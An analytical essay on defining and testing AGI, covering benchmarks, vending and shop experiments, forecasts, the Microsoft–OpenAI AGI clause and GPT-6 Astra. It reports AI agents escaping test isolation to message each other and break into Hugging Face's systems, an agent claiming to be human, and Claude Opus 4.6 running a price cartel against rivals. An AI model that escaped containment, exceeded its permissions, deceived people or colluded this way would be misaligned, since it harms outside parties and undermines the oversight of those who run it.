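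Legg had earlier described minimal AGI as an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, and estimated a 50% chance of reaching it by 2028 (The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*). A single agent could meet that description in an exam. The 2026 version also requires the agent to work with others as well as the average person does, an ability that tests such as GDPval do not measure.

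Imas and colleagues argue that today's AI coordinates poorly. They cite 2025 research in which systems of several AI agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, and adding agents lowered performance on step-by-step planning by 39% to 70%. They also quote OpenAI's Noam Brown, who gives the use of many agents less than 10% of the credit for recent breakthroughs. The failure rates are old by AI standards, and newer agents may do better.

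An incident in July 2026 is evidence both for and against the ability of AI agents to coordinate. During a cybersecurity test, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of the agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Imas and colleagues treat this as a failure of coordination, because the agents shared false beliefs about the test and didn't do the task they had been given. Infobae replies that agents can evidently already divide up work when they get immediate feedback, though they still can't set a company's goals or settle disputes between its departments. Both descriptions seem fair, since the agents worked together quite well on something nobody had asked them to do.

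The model also shows that AI could spread gradually or suddenly, depending on which of its abilities improves. In one version of the example, people refuse to work for less than 1. If AI's skills slowly improve, a firm that employs both people and AI replaces its specialists gradually. If AI's coordination improves instead, all 12 specialists keep their jobs until coordination reaches about 0.85, then lose them at once because firms made up only of AI have become cheaper. Narayanan's factory owners needed decades to reorganise, but new firms wouldn't have old factories to reorganise. However, the model compares economies after they have adjusted, so it can't show how long the new firms would take to find customers, raise money and get permission to operate.

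Imas and colleagues say that their scenarios are not forecasts, and they call the example's formula for output a little "ad hoc". Its AI workers are all identical, while a real company could use several models with different strengths. The exact wages and thresholds therefore matter less than the distinction between the two abilities. AI could beat every expert on GDPval and still leave people with paid work. It could also take over a large market with only ordinary skills, because thousands of copies work together well. A test of the labour-centred definition should therefore include whole AI organisations and compare their output and costs with those of human companies in the same business.

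## Testing the goal-centred definition: unfamiliar environments and open-ended aims

The labour-centred definition comes with a list of jobs that testers can sample from, but nobody has a comparable list of goals. People want to find a flat, open a shop or reconcile two cousins, and test designers have to pick just a few such aims.

Testers also have to decide how much of the real world to include. In a small artificial world, every agent can face the same conditions, but success there may not mean much elsewhere. Running a real shop tests an agent on a goal that matters outside the test, though it can be hard to tell how much of the profit is due to the agent.

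### Random environments

Nobody can compute universal intelligence, Legg and Hutter's score for success across all computable environments, but researchers can estimate it by testing an agent in a sample of those environments. Shane Legg and Joel Veness built a prototype of such a test, the Algorithmic IQ test, in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). A computer writes random programs in a simple programming language. Each program is an environment that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. The agent spends a fixed number of turns in each environment, and its score is its average reward.

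Sampling avoids the need to find the shortest description of each environment, because short programs turn up more often by chance. If the computer picks each bit at random, it will produce a particular 10-bit program about once in 1,000 attempts and a particular 20-bit program about once in a million. Simple environments therefore dominate the sample, roughly as the formula requires. The tester can stop programs that take too long to respond, so those that run forever cause few problems.

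A larger sample makes the estimate more precise, but the result still depends on the programming language, which researchers call the reference machine, as universal intelligence itself does. Two languages can produce different mixtures of environments. For example, 80% of the environments from one language might always reward the same action, while 20% reward two actions in turn. A second language might reverse those shares.

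| | Same action (reward per turn) | Alternating actions (reward per turn) | Score in first language | Score in second language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Agent B | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.76 | 0.94 |

Agent A wins in the first language and Agent B wins in the second, and a million more samples from each would not change that. Testers could use several languages and trust only the rankings that hold in all of them. This would work when one agent is much better than another but might leave close comparisons undecided.

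People would probably also do badly in most of these environments. Ordinary intelligence tests have the opposite problem. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) describes a 2003 experiment in which Sanghi and Dowe wrote simple programs to take standard IQ tests. The programs scored about as well as people, although nobody would have called them intelligent. A useful comparison needs environments that people can cope with but programmers cannot prepare for.

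### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is an attempt to provide such environments. It is a set of small video games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded. Players see a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody tells them what the shapes are, what the keys do or how to win. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) describes one game in which small patterned tiles indicate which of their neighbours must match a certain colour and which must differ from it. The player has to discover both this rule and that following it is the aim.

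The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, the designers wanted random play to solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, although they allowed easier opening levels. They also keep 110 of the 135 games private because they believe AI companies' training data covered the foundation's earlier puzzles. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used those puzzles' number codes for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned the codes.

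The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Legg and Hutter left efficiency out of their definition, but the foundation's definition requires it. If a person masters a game in 50 moves and a machine needs 10,000, the machine ends up with the same skill but is worse at acquiring skills. The foundation therefore scores players by how many actions they need the first time they see a game.

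If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions, an AI scores 100% for finishing in 10, 25% for 20 and 1% for 100, because the score squares the ratio of the baseline to the AI's action count. Unfinished levels score zero, and each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. An AI that matched the baseline on the first three levels of a five-level game and then got stuck would score (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 15, or 40%.

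The foundation tested 486 members of the public, with ten people trying each game, and accepted a game only if at least two of the ten finished it. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that each person can. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among only the people who completed it, or the higher of the two middle counts if the number of people is even. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. A score of 100% is therefore well above what an average person achieves.

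In March 2026 the best AI scored 0.5%. Some of the difficulty may have come from the pictures. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt five of the games as short strings of text and no longer found that people needed fewer steps than AI. This is only a rough indication, because some of the puzzles are spatial and could not be copied exactly. AI soon improved on the original games as well. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on its harness.

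### A model or a model with a memory?

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both results. The standard harness works the same way for every company's models and carries forward whatever notes the model keeps between moves. The other harness uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarise the conversation when it gets long.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
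|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two famous figures come from different effort settings, so it is fairer to compare scores at the same setting. At the higher setting, the model scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 98.6% with OpenAI's features. At the lower setting, it scored 54.8% and 99.9%, so the gap is large at both. More effort helped a lot in the standard harness but made hardly any difference with OpenAI's features. Perhaps the model spent much of its effort in the standard harness working out again things it had already learned.

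OpenAI had complained about this in July, when its GPT-5.6 Sol was scoring poorly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the history got too long. Turning on OpenAI's two memory features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Memory matters in these games because, as *VISTA* (2026) explains, each level reuses earlier rules and adds new ones.

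ARC Prize had good reason to distrust harnesses. A team at Duke University built one that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. If people put their own strategies for the games into a harness, the score partly measures those people's intelligence. OpenAI's memory features are different because they contain nothing about the games, and the company uses them in its ordinary products.

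The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes too much of the gap between Astra's two scores. The harness explains that gap, but it doesn't explain why Astra did so much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the private games in the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Even with the memory features, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% on the easier public games.

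A model needs some software around it to make a move, so no test measures a model by itself. The 62.7% score came from a model with a notebook, and the 99.9% score from a model with its usual memory. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. The higher score seems fairer for comparing AI with people, who don't forget their reasoning after every move. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness too, and it now reports both kinds of result.

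The choice of harness matters less if the standard is an average adult. The average tester scored about 48% on the easier games and would presumably have scored lower on the private ones, so Astra probably beats the average tester in either harness.

The boundary between model and harness also moves. ARC Prize points out that step-by-step reasoning began as a prompting technique and OpenAI later built it into its o1 model. Anyone using a definition that counts only the model's own abilities would have had to change their verdict when this happened, although users would have seen much the same system.

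Whether Astra acquires skills "as efficiently as a human" depends on whether efficiency is measured in actions, as ARC Prize does, or in money. With OpenAI's features and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But the 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 private games, or roughly $340 a game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they finished it.

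ARC Prize does not regard the result as proof of AGI, and said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not be proof either. The games have fixed rules and a definite end, and the same move in the same situation always has the same effect. Real situations are more complicated and open-ended. A supplier may change the price halfway through a negotiation, and a shopkeeper's work has no set end. A low score on ARC-AGI-3 was good evidence against AGI because it showed something that people could do and AI couldn't. A high score removes that evidence, but AI might still fail at other things that people can do.

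### Making money

In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a test with a much more open aim. An AI would receive $100,000 and have to turn it into $1 million by inventing a product, finding a manufacturer and selling the product online. Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* (2023) reported that Suleyman expected AI to pass within two years. In January 2026 Suleyman, by then in charge of AI at Microsoft, still described the test as the next big milestone. *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026) quotes a version that requires the AI to make the money legally.

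Hackaday's *The Turing Test Is Dead* (2023) objected that most people would fail this test, while a simple spreadsheet script that chose mutual funds could pass it given enough time. At 7% a year, $100,000 takes about 34 years to grow tenfold, so a deadline of a year or two would exclude the script. The objection about people is harder to answer. If only one person in a hundred could pass, an AI that passed would be far above the ordinary human level, and one that failed might still be above it. Without a human baseline, the test can't show whether an AI has reached human level.

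In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson, the two founders of the start-up Andon Labs, compared AI agents with a person at running a simulated vending machine. The agents started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, and had to find suppliers, order stock by email and set prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock over five runs, while the one person, who played for five hours, finished with $844. But the person kept selling throughout, whereas Sonnet sold nothing in some runs. In its shortest run, Sonnet tried to restock before a delivery had arrived, concluded that the business had failed, and reported the daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

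Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lasts for a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the money in the bank at the end. GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of $15,515 from the same $500 start, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times as much as Astra. That estimate doesn't show how a typical person would do, so Astra may be better than most people at this game while still missing most of the available profit.

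Real customers are harder to deal with. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. In the first phase, it lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius better tools, including a record of what each item had cost. It also made Claudius check prices and delivery times before promising anything, which helped a lot. The business expanded to New York and London and had far fewer loss-making weeks.

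Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI boss, named Seymour Cash, to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the boss tripled refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects that the business became profitable despite the AI boss. Both agents were still easy to fool. They were ready to sign an onion contract that is illegal under American law, and Claudius accepted a staff member's unsupported claim about a vote and announced that another employee was now the boss.

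Journalists at the Wall Street Journal were less gentle with the AI in their newsroom. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, it started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ran out of money.

In 2026 Andon Labs tried something close to Suleyman's test, but without the $1 million target. It gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a shop in San Francisco with two human employees, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Andon Labs signed the three-year lease at $7,500 a month, which comes to $90,000 in the first year. By September the shop was losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Many new shops with human managers also lose money, and the founders say they opened this one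 to study AI rather than to make a profit.

All these tests use money as the score, with a bank balance measuring how far one agent has achieved one aim. The labour-centred definition also uses money, but to weigh jobs by their wages. Running a shop is itself a job, so the same result can count as evidence under both definitions.

Scoring an agent by its bank balance can reward a clever move that the examiners didn't foresee, such as letting the shop to a coffee chain, but it rewards a dishonest move equally. When Claude Opus 4.6 competed against other AIs in a simulation, it organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3 and deliberately sent its rivals to expensive suppliers. Suleyman's word "legally" would rule out the cartel, but many unkind ways to make money are lawful. Money also doesn't measure success at aims such as making friends or winning a vote, so a test of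 the goal-centred definition that used only businesses would miss much of what people try to achieve.

### Luck, starting money and other people

An AI could pass Suleyman's test by staking its $100,000 on a fair bet with a one-in-ten chance of returning $1 million. If 1,000 AIs did this, about 100 would pass without any business skill. Critics can therefore argue that the result of an open-ended test depends mostly on luck, how much the agent started with, and who helped it.

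Repeated trials from the same starting point deal with luck fairly well. The gambler would succeed about twice in 20 attempts, and would succeed eight or more times in fewer than one in 2,000 sets of 20 attempts. If an AI turned $100,000 into $1 million in eight attempts out of 20, the result would almost certainly not be due to luck alone. The trials would need $2 million in starting capital, which a large AI company could easily afford.

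Small numbers of trials can still mislead. Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of the early models on Vending-Bench, averaged $572, up from its starting $500, but only because of one good run. The other four failed within days. In Vending-Bench 2, the margins on the averages are $1,074 for Astra and $2,094 for Opus 5. Astra's lead is unlikely to be luck if those margins are standard deviations across five runs, but it could be if they are standard errors, because the lead would then be slightly less than twice its uncertainty. Final balances also reveal little about why an agent succeeded, as *AutoVend* (2026) notes, so some newer tests trace gains and losses to particular actions.

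Giving every agent the same starting balance makes a comparison fair, but the result may apply only to that amount. Backlund and Petersson varied the starting balance for the small model GPT-4o mini. With $100 instead of $500, it sold far fewer items because the daily fee soon used up its money. With $2,500 it sold slightly more, though the runs varied too much to be sure. Testers could repeat the trials with several starting balances to see whether the same agents still do best.

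Other people and other agents are harder to hold constant. Running alone in Vending-Bench 2, Claude Opus 5 made $11,182 and GPT-5.6 Sol made $9,619. TechFeed reported that when both competed with a third model at the same location, Sol finished slightly ahead, with about $7,400 to Opus 5's $7,000. This illustrates that an agent's success depends on its rivals, though one round can't establish which model is the better competitor. Testers would have to try each agent against many different opponents, as chess federations do when they rate players.

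Repeated trials among real people aren't independent, because people remember earlier ones. Anthropic's staff grew tired of pressing Claudius for discounts and moved on to other tricks. If ten AI shops opened in one city, customers who found a way to get free goods at the first would soon try it at the other nine. Human shopkeepers face this problem too, but they can learn from the first loss, so a fair series of trials should let the AI keep its memories as well.

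Finding a good supplier or a reliable assistant is part of running a shop, so an agent that does this should get credit under the goal-centred definition. But when Claudius accepted the wrong chief executive, Anthropic's staff put Seymour Cash back in charge, and Claudius had done nothing to arrange that rescue. A fair trial would give a human manager and an AI manager similar shops, with the same cash, rent and staff, and count every rescue against the manager who needed it. Neither Project Vend nor Luna's shop had a human-run shop for comparison.

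## Which definition serves forecasts, contracts and claims of arrival better

A definition is operational if people who disagree about AI can apply it to the same system and agree on whether the system qualifies. Neither main definition of AGI is fully operational, because nobody has run long, fair trials of AI across a wide range of jobs or everyday goals. Forecasters, companies and courts have had to deal with the term anyway, and their experience is evidence about both definitions.

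### A gap of 69 years

In 2023 AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people (high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI), and when they could do the same for every occupation (full automation of labour). The researchers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in a review for the research organisation RAND titled *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, treat this as the most recent large survey of its kind as of early 2026.

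The order of the two dates is as odd as the gap between them. The researchers put full automation 69 years after HLMI, but it should arrive no later than HLMI. A nurse's job consists of tasks such as giving injections, keeping records and calming frightened patients. If machines can do every task, they can do all of those, and therefore the whole job.

A respondent could expect machines to master every separate task well before they can combine the tasks into a job. But combining them is arguably a task too, and 69 years seems a long time for machines to take to learn it.

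The questionnaire probably explains some of the gap. Grace and colleagues, who ran the survey, note that only the HLMI questions included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents asked about full automation had also just estimated dates for particular occupations, such as surgeon. Someone who has been thinking about how hard it would be to replace a surgeon may well choose a later date than someone thinking about "tasks" in general.

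Some respondents may also have confused feasibility with adoption. The instructions told them to consider only feasibility, but a review by Sarma and colleagues says full automation also requires "economic deployment". In places, they also define HLMI by the much easier "most human professions" standard from Müller and Bostrom's survey. Language models drafted most of the review and people checked it, so these inconsistencies may just be careless editing. But if these definitions can get mixed up in a specialist review, busy researchers could also confuse them when filling in a questionnaire.

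The wording of the question affected the forecasts more than a year of news did. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which came before and after the release of ChatGPT, both dates moved earlier, from 2060 to 2047 for HLMI and from 2164 to 2116 for full automation. The HLMI date moved by 13 years, less than a fifth of the gap between the answers to the two questions. If a forecaster compares a date for "every task" with somebody else's date for "every occupation", the difference may therefore mostly reflect the wording. Comparing answers to the same question over time is more useful.

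The labour-centred definition at least has a series of forecasts, because the large surveys of researchers have asked about professions, tasks and occupations. There is no comparable series for when AI will match people at achieving goals. The existing forecasts are old, though, and predate most of the progress in AI agents.

In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published a newer survey that asked about more specific events. According to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of its experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave it 30% or less. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the problems, about the equations of fluid flow. The experts had disagreed as widely as people do about AGI, but their question had a checkable answer, so people could check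 who had been too cautious.

### Questions with fixed rules

Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of many forecasters, needs rules for deciding when an event has happened. It has run two well-known questions about AGI, one for a "weakly general" system and one with a higher standard. Both require a single system that can do everything on a list.

| Kind of ability | "Weakly general" question | Stronger question |
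|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges who try to expose the machine |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Score 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, and reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American school exam | Average 90% on exam questions from many subjects, with at least 75% in each |
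| Other mental skills | Learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge in under 100 hours of play | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Physical skill | None | Assemble a detailed model car from instructions |

These rules are far more precise than "most economically valuable work", but some are out of date. The Loebner Prize no longer runs. The weaker question also requires that a system have seen fewer than ten SAT exams in training, and today's models have probably seen many more because they learn from so much of the internet. A model could easily be good enough at mathematics and still break that rule.

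The rules also measure something different from either definition of AGI. An AI that could do every desk job might not resolve the stronger question for years because it lacked hands good enough to build the car. Another could pass all four parts and still do its job badly enough to lose its employer's best client. Yudkowsky's argument about shortcuts implies that an AI judged by a fixed list would get no credit for clever methods that the list's writers didn't foresee.

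Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for AGI on Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. They note that Metaculus's rules set a lower standard than many common definitions, and they suspect that concrete rules generally lead to earlier dates because a narrow target is easier to reach than the broad idea behind it. The 2033 date is therefore a forecast of when a system will satisfy Metaculus's rules. Anyone who wants to know when AI will be able to do most jobs or run a shop has to add a guess about how long those will take.

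### Separating work from goals

Sarma and colleagues list several meanings of AGI, two of which resemble the main definitions. "Economic task completion" means doing most economically valuable work at or above human level. "Autonomous goal-pursuit" means independently forming complex goals and pursuing them in many fields, without people specifying the methods. This second meaning is stricter than the goal-centred definition, because a shopkeeper who is good at achieving an owner's aims meets the goal-centred definition without ever choosing the aims.

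They use the economic meaning for their own review because it emphasises measurable performance. But they warn that a system might meet it without pursuing goals autonomously, which is the behaviour that worries safety researchers. A government that prepared for AGI by watching only the labour market might be ready for unemployment at the right time but look for dangerous autonomy too early. It could also look for danger too late, since a system might become dangerous in one field, such as cybersecurity, long before it could do most work.

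The review also distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when ordinary products use it, and when it measurably affects society. So a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right. In 2024 exercises, people role-playing an AGI crisis gave very different policy advice depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

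Sarma and colleagues found that people who work in the same organisation, look at the same data and share a definition still often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive. Agreeing on a clearer definition would therefore not end the argument, but it would make it possible to tell which forecasts turned out to be right.

### The Microsoft–OpenAI clause

For several years, billions of dollars depended on the meaning of AGI. Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI in return for rights to its technology and a share of its revenue, but their agreement limited what Microsoft would receive once OpenAI reached AGI. Public reports suggest that, under the terms in force from 2019, OpenAI itself made the first decision about whether it had reached AGI (Aguilera Briones follows the clause from 2019 to 2026).

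OpenAI and Microsoft both had a large financial interest in whether AGI had been reached. Suppose OpenAI owed Microsoft 20% of $40 billion in yearly revenue, and reaching AGI ended the payments. Declaring AGI two years earlier would save OpenAI $16 billion and cost Microsoft the same amount.

In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed to a contract that tied AGI to systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profit. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* attributes this report to the news site The Information. Accountants already measure profit, so this threshold looks much easier to apply than a definition based on work or goals. But Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, ask what it would mean for an AI to "generate" a profit. If the contract counted only a product's income and costs, they argue, the threshold would only set how long Microsoft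 could benefit, perhaps about ten years.

Profit is also a poor measure of how much work AI can do. Suppose one company's AI does $1 trillion worth of office work a year but, because of fierce competition, costs $980 billion to run, leaving a profit of $20 billion. Another company's AI can only design drugs, but its patents bring in $150 billion a year at a cost of $50 billion. The second company would reach the $100 billion threshold in one year and the first in five, although the first company's AI does far more of the economy's work.

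Fletcher and Khan add that the threshold may have rewarded delay and vagueness about what the systems could do. That seems right for Microsoft, which gained from every year without AGI. OpenAI had the opposite incentive once it was close to the threshold, so it made sense not to let OpenAI decide alone whether the threshold had been met.

In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The revenue share would last until the panel did so, according to Microsoft (2025). The contract's definition of AGI was not public, so outsiders could not predict the panel's decision or check its reasoning afterwards.

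OpenAI announced that the new terms would also subject Microsoft's models to limits based on computing power if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared it. Computing power is easier to measure than intelligence, but Sarma and colleagues warn that such limits are crude, because the same amount of computing can produce models of very different ability and a company can design its models to stay just under the limit.

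The panel arrangement lasted about six months. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the contractual definition and the process were still unchanged (Willison, 2026). On 27 April they amended the agreement so that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive.

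Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) read the wording about progress as the end of the AGI clause, but Aguilera Briones points out that the public documents don't explain why the companies made the change or whether the panel still has any role. According to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026), Brockman told reporters in September that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger.

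The companies had used a decision by one party, reportedly a profit figure, and then a panel to determine whether AGI had been reached. They ended with dates and a sum of money, which two companies can apply without agreeing about intelligence. This suggests that even companies with excellent lawyers would rather avoid an AGI clause, though it doesn't prove that a workable one is impossible. OpenAI's investment agreement with Amazon has also contained a clause about AGI, according to Reporter.gr's *OpenAI εναντίον Anthropic*, which relays the Financial Times.

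A contract that had to depend on AI's abilities could make better use of the labour-centred definition. Fletcher and Khan describe an "Economic Turing Test" from Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI agent passes the test for a job if it does the work and the employer decides to hire it without knowing that it is an AI. Once AI can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by money, Mann would call it transformative. This proposal includes a pass mark and a way to weight jobs, and it leaves the standard of quality to employers, who are used to judging it. The parties would still have to agree on the list of jobs, the length of the trial and what the AI may cost. Physical jobs would need a different test, since an employer would notice that the worker was a robot.

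It is harder to think of an equivalent for the goal-centred definition. The parties could agree to let an AI run 20 shops and compare its results with those of human managers, but each party would have a financial reason to dispute whether running shops was a fair sample of human goals.

### Courts, laws and specific dangers

The same problem reached court in 2024, when Elon Musk sued OpenAI and claimed that GPT-4 and two of its successors were already a form of AGI, as Fletcher and Khan recount. GPT-4 later scored only 27% on Hendrycks and colleagues' test. Neither OpenAI's charter nor that test supports Musk's claim, though a judge who thought AGI only had to be general, even if it was weak, might have accepted it.

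Companies' own safety rules mostly avoid the term "AGI". Sarma and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind apply stronger precautions when a model reaches a specific dangerous capability, whether or not it is generally intelligent. For example, OpenAI decided that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that the model could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The company therefore added safety testing, delayed the release and restricted the model's strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers (Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Brockman's statement about AGI at the launch led to none of these measures.

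Legislators have also tried listing traits. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. Such a list would let a regulator act before anyone had settled whether a system was superintelligent. But it would work only if each trait was narrow enough, and the magazine Reason argued in November that the ban would criminalise today's AI.

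### The claim for GPT-6 Astra

Brockman's claim on 3 September 2026 was softer than some headlines. Fried reported that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Brockman said that people looking back in a few years might well choose "about this time" and "about this model" as the moment AGI arrived. According to Siegler, he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term. Business Standard noted that OpenAI did not formally claim AGI in its launch materials.

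Days earlier Sam Altman had used nearly the same words as Siegler, calling AGI "an irrelevant marketing term" (Hindustan Times). The two executives do not quite contradict each other. If a term is vague enough, one person can dismiss it and another can say it feels appropriate, and no evidence about Astra could prove either wrong. An investor or regulator would have learned little about what Astra could do from either statement.

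OpenAI's charter is more specific, and its definition of AGI in terms of economically valuable work still applies. At the launch, Brockman and OpenAI gave many reasons to be impressed by Astra, but only some of them are relevant to that definition.

| Reason | Definition it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI models are solving mathematics problems that had been open for a century | Mostly goal-centred, since nobody had a method for them | Whether the ability extends to other kinds of aim |
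| AI can speed up the economy | Labour-centred | How much of the work AI can do by itself |
| AI can help people in their personal lives | Goal-centred | How it compares with a capable human helper |
| Astra can use ordinary software through a screen, keyboard and mouse | Both | Whether it can do whole jobs or reach aims that take months |
| Astra did very well on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games | Goal-centred | How it copes where the rules are not fixed |

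Brockman gave the first three reasons in one answer, which Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release* quotes. One of OpenAI's own examples fits the personal reason well. In 2 minutes 51 seconds, Astra did a job search that would take a person five hours. Finding a job matters a great deal to people, but hardly anyone is paid to look for their own, so the task would add almost nothing to a measure of economically valuable work.

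The argument about computer use deserves the most weight. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports Brockman's claim that companies had been held back by having to write special software to connect AI to every program. An agent that uses the same screen and controls as a person can work without that software. It could then move from a spreadsheet to a tax form to a design program, which makes it more general under both definitions, although operating an accountant's software is only part of an accountant's job.

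Business Standard divides the charter's definition into autonomy and breadth of work, and judges that Astra made more progress on autonomy than any earlier OpenAI model. There was less evidence of progress on breadth of work. Tech Trenches points out that OpenAI left GDPval, its own test of professional tasks, out of the launch materials. OpenAI did publish results from other tests of office work, so the omission may not mean much. Astra scored 41.4% on one of them, AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a multi-step workflow. Such scores don't measure shares of the economy, but they provide no evidence that Astra outperforms people at most work.

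If the charter's "economically valuable work" includes physical jobs, the claim fails, because Astra works only through a computer and, by Dingel and Neiman's figures, people can do less than half of American work from home. Someone who thinks the charter covers only desk work can't use this argument and would have to wait for trials of whole jobs.

It is less clear whether Astra qualifies as AGI under the goal-centred definition. Its results on unfamiliar games are strong evidence that it does, but in a simulated business it earned about a quarter of what a good human strategy could make. Nobody has agreed how much each result should count, so supporters and critics can each emphasise the one that favours their view without misusing the definition.

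OpenAI has not always kept to the charter's wording. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) gives the company's definition as systems generally smarter than humans. By that standard, Astra's mathematics would count for much more, and its lack of hands would hardly matter.

Others in the industry date the arrival of AGI differently. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, called Astra AGI, but he had said in March 2026 that AGI had already been achieved (Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*). If he was right in March, Astra can't have been the first AGI.

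### Earlier arguments that AGI had not arrived

Two writers had rejected similar claims earlier in 2026, before Astra existed. In January, Ajeya Cotra objected to calling Claude Opus 4.5 AGI, as described above. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, made a longer argument later, when GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were current.

In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd checked AI against four prominent definitions and concluded that it met none of them. The models were superhuman at some mental tasks but worse than almost everyone at others. They struggled to manage tasks longer than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom. They often failed to find their way around websites, fell for scams when running a vending machine, and learned little that lasted beyond about a week.

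These are good reasons under the goal-centred definition, because they concern ordinary aims that most adults can achieve. But they go out of date quickly. Astra is much better at using websites than the models Todd had in mind, and the time horizons that METR measures have grown a lot since then. The bathroom and scam examples are still harder to dismiss, since neither is much like METR's tasks. A critic who argues from examples will need new ones every few months, and people who believe AGI has arrived will accuse the critic of changing the standard.

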